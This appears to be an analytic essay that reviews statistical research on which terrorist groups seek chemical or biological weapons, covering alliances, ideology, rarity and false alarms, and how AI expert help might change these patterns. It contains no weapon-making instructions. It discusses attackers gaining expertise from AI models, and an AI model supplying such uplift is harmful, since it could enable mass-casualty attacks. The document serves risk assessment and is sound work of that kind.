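Since 2008, political scientists have compared hundreds of groups, most of which never sought chemical or biological weapons, because case studies of only the groups that did cannot show how they differed from the others. A group's ideology (the usual measure of motive) is a weaker predictor of pursuit than the typologies suggest, and its alliances are a stronger one. But nearly all the data come from a time when expertise was scarce, so these patterns may not hold for people who can get expert help from an AI model.

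### Which groups kill the most people

Asal and Rethemeyer (2008), in *The Nature of the Beast*, compared 395 terrorist organisations active between 1998 and 2005. Only 39% had killed anyone, while a few had killed a great many, so the researchers used negative binomial regression, which suits such uneven counts. Larger groups killed more people, as did groups that controlled territory or had more allies. Ideology also mattered, with leftist, anarchist and environmentalist groups much less likely to kill at all. A group's age, state sponsorship and home country did not predict how many people it killed.

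This study had only one set of values for each group, so it could not show whether having allies made groups deadlier or deadlier groups attracted allies. Asal, Phillips and Rethemeyer later returned to the question with yearly data.

The effect of size is also a poor guide to how deadly a single attack will be. Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, studied attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2008 and found that groups attack more often as they grow and gain experience, but their attacks do not become more severe. A large group can therefore kill more people in total without being more likely to cause a massacre in any one attack. This matters for biological weapons because a single attack with one might cause mass casualties.

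Size is only one aspect of organisation. Logan (2020), in *From Simple to Sophisticated*, distinguishes between how structured a group's activities are and how much authority is concentrated in its leaders. Groups with more structured activities were deadlier, both overall and in attacks on well-protected targets.

The scope of a group's aims may explain how many people it kills better than its religion does. James Piazza argued in 2009 that Islamist groups differ too much in the casualties they cause for Islamism to be the explanation. He distinguished "strategic" groups, which have limited aims much like those of secular liberation movements, from "abstract/universal" groups affiliated with al-Qaeda's global network. In his cross-national analysis and a case study of Iraq after the 2003 invasion, this distinction explained casualty rates better than ideology did. Alaimo and Tong later also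 found that groups with more universal aims killed more people per attack.

Klein (2016) reanalysed Piazza's casualty data and argued against concentrating on ideology, because it also mattered whether an attack was transnational, with attackers, victims or audience from different countries. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a group with global aims has more reason to attack foreigners. Dawson (2024) reviews the wider literature in *Is Religious Terrorism More Dangerous?* and describes the role of religious ideology in terrorism as still much disputed.

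### Counting chemical and biological plots

These studies mostly measure deaths from guns and bombs. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the main source is the Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN) database from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced the database with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. The database covers plots and attempts to acquire materials as well as attacks.

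*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes the successor dataset, which has 593 events up to June 2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. Most of the attacks used chemicals, and only 28 used a biological agent. Since 2011, every recorded biological attack has used a toxin (a poison that living things produce, such as ricin) rather than a living germ. The attacks killed at least 546 people over 35 years, about two per attack, and only 65 attacks are known to have killed anyone.

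| Ideology or motive | Events | Attacks or attempted attacks | Share that reached this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 | 35% |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 | 44% |
| Cult | 44 | 27 | 61% |
| Criminal, possibly with an ideological element | 43 | 12 | 28% |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 | 68% |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 | 100% |
| All others, including unknown | 96 | 67 | 70% |

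Binder labels the last column "success", but it probably reflects how people discover plots as much as how well attackers carry them out. Opponents of abortion are unlikely to have gone through with every attack they considered, and it is more likely that nobody recorded the plans they gave up. The low figure for right-wing attackers could mean that they were incompetent or that the police were watching them closely.

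The table also does not show which kind of group is most likely to seek these weapons. Islamists account for a third of the events, but there were also many Islamist groups, and one group can account for dozens of events. Answering that question requires data on the groups that did not seek these weapons.

### Which groups seek these weapons

Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer (2012), in *Connections Can Be Toxic*, made this comparison for CBRN weapons. Groups were more likely to seek these weapons if they had allies or were based in authoritarian countries with strong links to the world economy. Religious ideology had no significant effect, contrary to earlier case studies.

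Accounts differ on whether the study linked group size to the pursuit of CBRN weapons. START's *New study shows alliances and not religious ideology are key to forecasting* reports that larger groups are more likely to seek them, but *Breaking taboos*, a 2023 article on insurgent groups, lists size among the factors that were not significant in the 2012 study.

Ackerman, Bale and colleagues (2014), in *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries*, extended the work to 580 groups that had committed terrorism or fought in an armed conflict between 1998 and 2007. Each observation covered one group in one year. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The table gives their estimates of how much that probability changes, in percentage points, when a factor goes from its lowest to its highest value in the data. "Seeking" covers everything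 from an early plan to actual use.

| Factor | Using or trying to use a chemical weapon | Seeking a chemical weapon | Seeking a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of allies | 4.4 | 25.7 | 6.1 |
| Number of rivals | 3.4 | 2.7 (weak evidence) | not significant |
| Deaths the group caused that year | 1.9 | 99.4 | almost 100 |
| Leftist ideology | 0.5 (weak evidence) | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Islamist ideology (any religious ideology for biological weapons) | not significant | 3.0 | 1.1 |
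| Size and age | not significant | not significant | not significant |

Ackerman and colleagues conclude that ideology has a modest role and that alliances and rivalries matter far more. Their comparison somewhat understates the role of ideology, though. The figure for ideology compares Islamist groups with other groups, while the figure for allies compares a group that has none with the best-connected group in the data. The average group had about one ally. Having 15 allies raised the probability of seeking a chemical weapon by 2.9 percentage points, about as much as being Islamist did. Either would be a large relative increase, since the average group's probability was 0.67%.

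The evidence against ideology as a predictor is stronger for the use of chemical weapons. Islamist aims alone had no significant effect, and combining them with ethnonationalist aims added less than one point. Each additional rival added between 0.5 and 1.5 points, and each additional ally added less than 0.1.

The figures for deaths are also misleading because the highest value is 2,996. A group that killed 100 people in a year was only about one percentage point more likely to seek a chemical weapon than one that killed nobody.

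These estimates all rest on few cases. The data include 15 organisation-years with chemical use or attempted use, 13 in which a group sought biological weapons, and one in which a group tried to use them. When the researchers repeated the biological analysis with a regression designed for rare events, only the number of allies clearly raised the probability in both versions.

Missing information could also have produced some of the results. Ackerman and colleagues assumed that groups of unknown size had fewer than 100 members, and that two groups had no relationship unless there was clear evidence of one. Journalists and intelligence agencies watch notorious groups closely, so they are likely to find more of their allies and more of their weapons plots. Alliances and plots could therefore appear together in the data even if obscure groups had just as many of both. Breiger (2016) examines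 the reliability of POICN and of statistical models that use it, and quotes a warning that policymakers must be told when different assumptions about missing data lead to different conclusions.

*Breaking taboos* measures motive differently, by considering what 140 insurgent groups did between 1998 and 2012 as well as what they believed. Groups that attacked cultural heritage sites were more likely to pursue CBRN weapons, which the article attributes to a general willingness to break taboos in order to shock people. A group with no allies and no such attack had less than a 1% chance of CBRN activity in a given year. The chance rose to almost 6% if the group had attacked a heritage site, and to nearly 50% if it also had more than ten allies. Only eight groups had attacked such sites, so these figures are uncertain. Religious ideology again had no significant effect, and neither did the number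 of people a group had killed, which had been one of the strongest predictors in the 2014 study.

### What rarity does to a prediction

As with warning signs among employees, even a strong predictor can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. *Breaking taboos* counts 433 uses of CBRN weapons among 181,691 terrorist incidents from 1970 to 2017, or 0.24%.

Ackerman and colleagues flagged a group for a given year if its estimated probability of using a chemical weapon was at least 1.3%, ten times the average group's. They then compared the flags with what the groups had done.

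| | Used or tried to use a chemical weapon | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 172 | 179 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 2,644 | 2,649 |
| Total | 12 | 2,816 | 2,828 |

The probability that a flagged group used a chemical weapon that year is 7/179, or 3.9%. For an unflagged group it is 5/2,649, or 0.19%. The regression therefore found a set of groups about 20 times as dangerous as the rest, and yet 96% of its warnings were false. (The researchers' own list of probabilities puts one of the seven correctly flagged cases below the threshold, so the true number may be six.)

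Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. The regression classified 93.7% of organisation-years correctly, but flagging none of them would have been correct for 99.6%.

The results for seeking a weapon vary with the threshold as well as the weapon.

| Prediction | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Missed | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking a chemical weapon | 64 | 16 | 30 | 25% |
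| Seeking a biological weapon | 823 | 8 | 1 | 1% |
| Seeking a biological weapon, stricter threshold | 104 | 7 | 2 | 7% |

Ackerman and colleagues recommend using the regressions to narrow down which groups deserve scrutiny, not to identify future attackers. Some false alarms would have been worth investigating, such as years in which al-Qaeda sought chemical weapons but did not use them. But the researchers tested the regressions on the same data they used to fit them, so the results would probably be worse for new groups. The study period also begins three years after Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack, so the best-known case did not affect the results.

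The regression's correct predictions were mostly for large, notorious organisations such as Hamas and FARC. Its five misses included the Scottish National Liberation Army, whose estimated probability was 0.1%. For AI misuse, the misses matter more than the false alarms, because small, obscure attackers like this one might gain most from a model's help.

Few of those who try to use these weapons cause mass casualties. In a separate part of their study, Ackerman and colleagues examined people and groups whose involvement with chemical or biological weapons was well documented. Of the 126 who pursued chemical weapons, 69% used one, compared with 25% of the 44 who pursued biological weapons. More than 90% of these attackers killed fewer than five people. One reason, according to an NDU Press article (2018), is that someone who acquires anthrax bacteria may still be unable to spread them efficiently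 enough to cause mass casualties.

### Did the others lack the will or the means?

For an AI developer, it matters why groups with allies were more likely to seek these weapons. Allies might have supplied expertise and materials that other groups couldn't get, or groups that make alliances might also be more inclined to want such weapons. A regression on past behaviour cannot easily distinguish these explanations, but their implications differ greatly once a model can supply the expertise.

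Suppose there are 100 well-connected groups and 1,000 isolated ones, and a group pursues a weapon only if it both wants one and has the means to start. The next table uses invented numbers to compare the two explanations, then shows the effect of an AI model that gives 20% of each kind of group the means to start.

| Explanation | Groups | Want the weapon | Have the means | Pursue it now | Pursue it with the model |
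|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies supply the means | 100 connected | 10% | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| | 1,000 isolated | 10% | 2% | 2 | 20 |
| Connected groups have more will | 100 connected | 10% | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| | 1,000 isolated | 1% | 20% | 2 | 2 |

Under either explanation, the historical record would show two connected groups and two isolated groups pursuing the weapon, so connected groups would appear ten times as likely to pursue it. But with the model, the total would rise from 4 to 22 if the first explanation is right and stay at 4 if the second is. In the first case, it would be a serious mistake to assume that isolated groups would remain as harmless as before.

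Some results help separate will from means. Having rivals is unlikely to improve a group's knowledge of chemistry, so the effect of rivalry on chemical use probably reflects will. Ackerman and colleagues connect it with "outbidding", in which groups compete for support through more extreme violence. The results on state sponsorship also suggest that will matters. A sponsor can provide money and experts, but among the 59 organisation-years in which a group sought chemical weapons, the probability of use was about 45 percentage points lower if the group had a sponsor. The researchers think that states restrain their proxies for fear of retaliation.

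Other results suggest that means matter. In both the 2014 and 2023 studies, groups in richer countries were more likely to seek these weapons, though the evidence in 2014 was weak. Ackerman and colleagues suggest this is because precursor chemicals are easier to buy there. But they were surprised that larger groups were no more likely to use chemical weapons, since a larger group should be more likely to include someone with the right skills. This is only weak evidence against skill being the main constraint, because they had to guess the size of some groups.

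START's *New study examines factors contributing to CBRN pursuit* reports that a group's lethality, its alliances and a wealthy home country were associated with seeking a CBRN weapon, but not necessarily with the ability to acquire one. A factor that predicts attempts may therefore predict success poorly, and success is the outcome uplift trials measure.

The hardest problem is that the data leave out many people who wanted such weapons but lacked the means to pursue them. Someone who wanted a biological weapon in 1995 but had no idea how to begin would have left no plot for a court or newspaper to record. Ackerman and colleagues warn that even plots that got started may never come to light if the plotters gave up. Binder adds that some perpetrators of successful conventional attacks may first have considered a CBRN weapon without anyone finding out.

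Education may have influenced which individuals pursued CBRN weapons. Binder describes a second database of 541 people who used or tried to use them. Of the 148 whose education is known, 105 had at least some higher education. That share may be too high, because reporters are more likely to mention a suspect's doctorate than the lack of one. Binder also finds that attackers generally had little chemical or biological skill. The two findings are compatible, since many people with degrees know nothing about microbiology, and crude poisoning requires little expertise.

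Twelve people in this database carried out plots that killed five or more people, and these plots killed 203 people in total. Only one of the twelve is known to have had an advanced education, so skill did not set them apart. But sophisticated biological work was extremely rare, and Binder found it only in crimes involving insiders. An AI model would matter most for attacks that require such work, and the historical record contains very little evidence on how many people would attempt them if they could.

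### The case that easier access would change little

Many terrorism researchers would object that groups avoid these weapons mainly because they have better options. Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2017), in *Choose Your Weapon*, note that modern terrorists rely almost exclusively on guns and bombs, and explain a group's choice between the two by its goals and size. Their study does not cover CBRN weapons, but it supports the idea that groups choose weapons to suit their purposes rather than simply using the deadliest ones they can get.

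*Breaking taboos* gives several reasons why a group might choose conventional weapons over CBRN weapons. Conventional weapons usually kill more people per attack, while CBRN weapons are less predictable, may provoke severe reprisals and may drive supporters away. If these reasons explain why most groups never pursued CBRN weapons, most would remain uninterested even if an AI model explained how to make a nerve agent.

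Abandoned plots are partly consistent with this view. Binder counts 32 abandoned CBRN plots, and in at least 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. In 2016, for example, a couple in Britain planned to use ricin and then switched to a bomb. They still wanted to attack, but had changed their judgement of which weapon would work. That judgement depends partly on how difficult each weapon is to make, so an AI model that helped them make ricin might have kept them from switching.

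A model could therefore weaken some of the strategic reasons for avoiding these weapons, because unreliability, long delays and the risk of poisoning oneself are all partly due to a lack of expertise. It would not change how supporters or state sponsors react. Forest (2012), in *Framework for Analyzing the Future Threat of WMD Terrorism*, similarly argues that forecasts must allow for changes in both practical and strategic constraints, since either could make a group more willing or more able to seek such weapons.

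Binder is also undecided about insurgents, who have shown very little interest in biological weapons. The report attributes this to their limited technical resources, but adds that they may also have seen little value in such weapons.

The argument is weakest for people who have no supporters or sponsor to lose. The regressions cover only organisations, but 184 of the 541 individuals in Binder's second database acted alone, and 136 of them had criminal motives. All twelve people whose plots killed five or more had criminal motives. For such people, horrifying the public may not be a disadvantage, and difficulty or the fear of arrest could more often stop them.

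The trend since 2000 gives some support to the sceptics. Ideologically motivated CBRN events have generally become rarer, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten, even though information about chemistry and biology became much easier to find online over the same period. But the data end in June 2024, before models were as capable as they are now, so they provide little evidence about the effect of expert-level help. Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, expect technologies that make acquisition easier to sustain, and possibly increase, the danger of a true mass-casualty attack, but they warn against exaggerating the threat.

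### Motive as a way to estimate numbers

Motive passes the first of the three tests, because an assessor can describe it separately for the cases with and without AI. For example, a cult that expects the apocalypse can want it to happen whether or not it has access to a model. The assessor needs to estimate separately whether an attacker will act on a motive, because a model may change that decision.

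Testers cannot build a motive into a capability test. They could ask participants to pretend to be cult members, but this would reveal little about how long real members would persist or what risks they would accept. Motive passes the second test because a risk estimate can still depend on it. The number of people who would try depends on motive, and an assessor has to combine that number with their chance of success.

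The evidence on the third test is mixed. Broad ideological labels are weak predictors of who will use a chemical weapon, although leftist and Islamist groups were somewhat more likely than others to seek one. Rivalry and a record of breaking taboos look more informative, but there is little data on either. It seems reasonable to keep motive as a dimension but drop the assumption that religious groups are dangerous and secular ones are not. Assessors would do better to ask whether attackers have supporters who would object, are competing for attention, or have already done things that similar groups refuse to do.

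Historical counts are a starting point for estimating how many people might pursue these weapons. Binder's main database averages about 17 events and 8 attacks a year, but it leaves out purely criminal cases. A prototype database of those cases lists 71 events, mostly between 2014 and 2023, which killed at least 64 people and injured at least 3,180. Using only the first database would miss cases like the criminal group that released chloropicrin, a toxic fumigant, in Hawaiian nightclubs. Even combined, the two counts underestimate how many people would try with a model's help, because they cannot include those who were interested but never started. It would be sensible to calculate the risk for several multiples of the historical number and see whether the decision about a model changes.

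### Size, cohesion and alliances

An assessor can state a group's size with and without AI, and testers can compare individuals with teams of five or ten. But there is little good evidence that size matters for unconventional weapons. Size predicted total deaths in the 2008 study, which may only mean that larger groups attacked more often, and it did not predict the pursuit of CBRN weapons in the 2014 or 2023 studies. If AI agents can do more of the work, these results will become even less informative. Headcount is still useful for showing how many people can do physical tasks, which an assessor can record under resources, and how many might inform on the group.

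Cohesion is harder to use. A group can be equally cohesive with and without AI, but researchers can't create years of loyalty to a leader in a trial. They can give one team a clear division of labour and leave another to organise itself, which would test the structuring of activities that Logan found in deadlier groups. Logan's evidence concerns deaths from terrorism in general, and none of the CBRN studies measures cohesion directly. A model could also make cohesion less important by letting one person do work that once required a cohesive group. There is too little evidence to make cohesion a separate dimension for AI misuse.

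Alliances have the best statistical support of the three. They were associated with deadlier groups in a 2008 study and with the pursuit of CBRN weapons in studies from 2012, 2014 and 2023. A count of allies cannot be applied to AI misuse as it stands, because it does not show what the allies provide. An AI model may replace an ally who offers technical advice, but not one who supplies chemicals or a safe place to work. It also would not easily replace an ally whose approval makes a forbidden weapon seem legitimate.

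An assessor should therefore record what each ally contributes. Testers can reproduce some of these contributions, for example by giving one team a human specialist to consult, a second team an AI model and a third team neither. If the second team did as well as the first, this would suggest that isolated groups can now get technical advice that once required an ally. The historical difference between connected and isolated groups would then be a poor guide to the future, at least for weapons whose ingredients anyone can buy.
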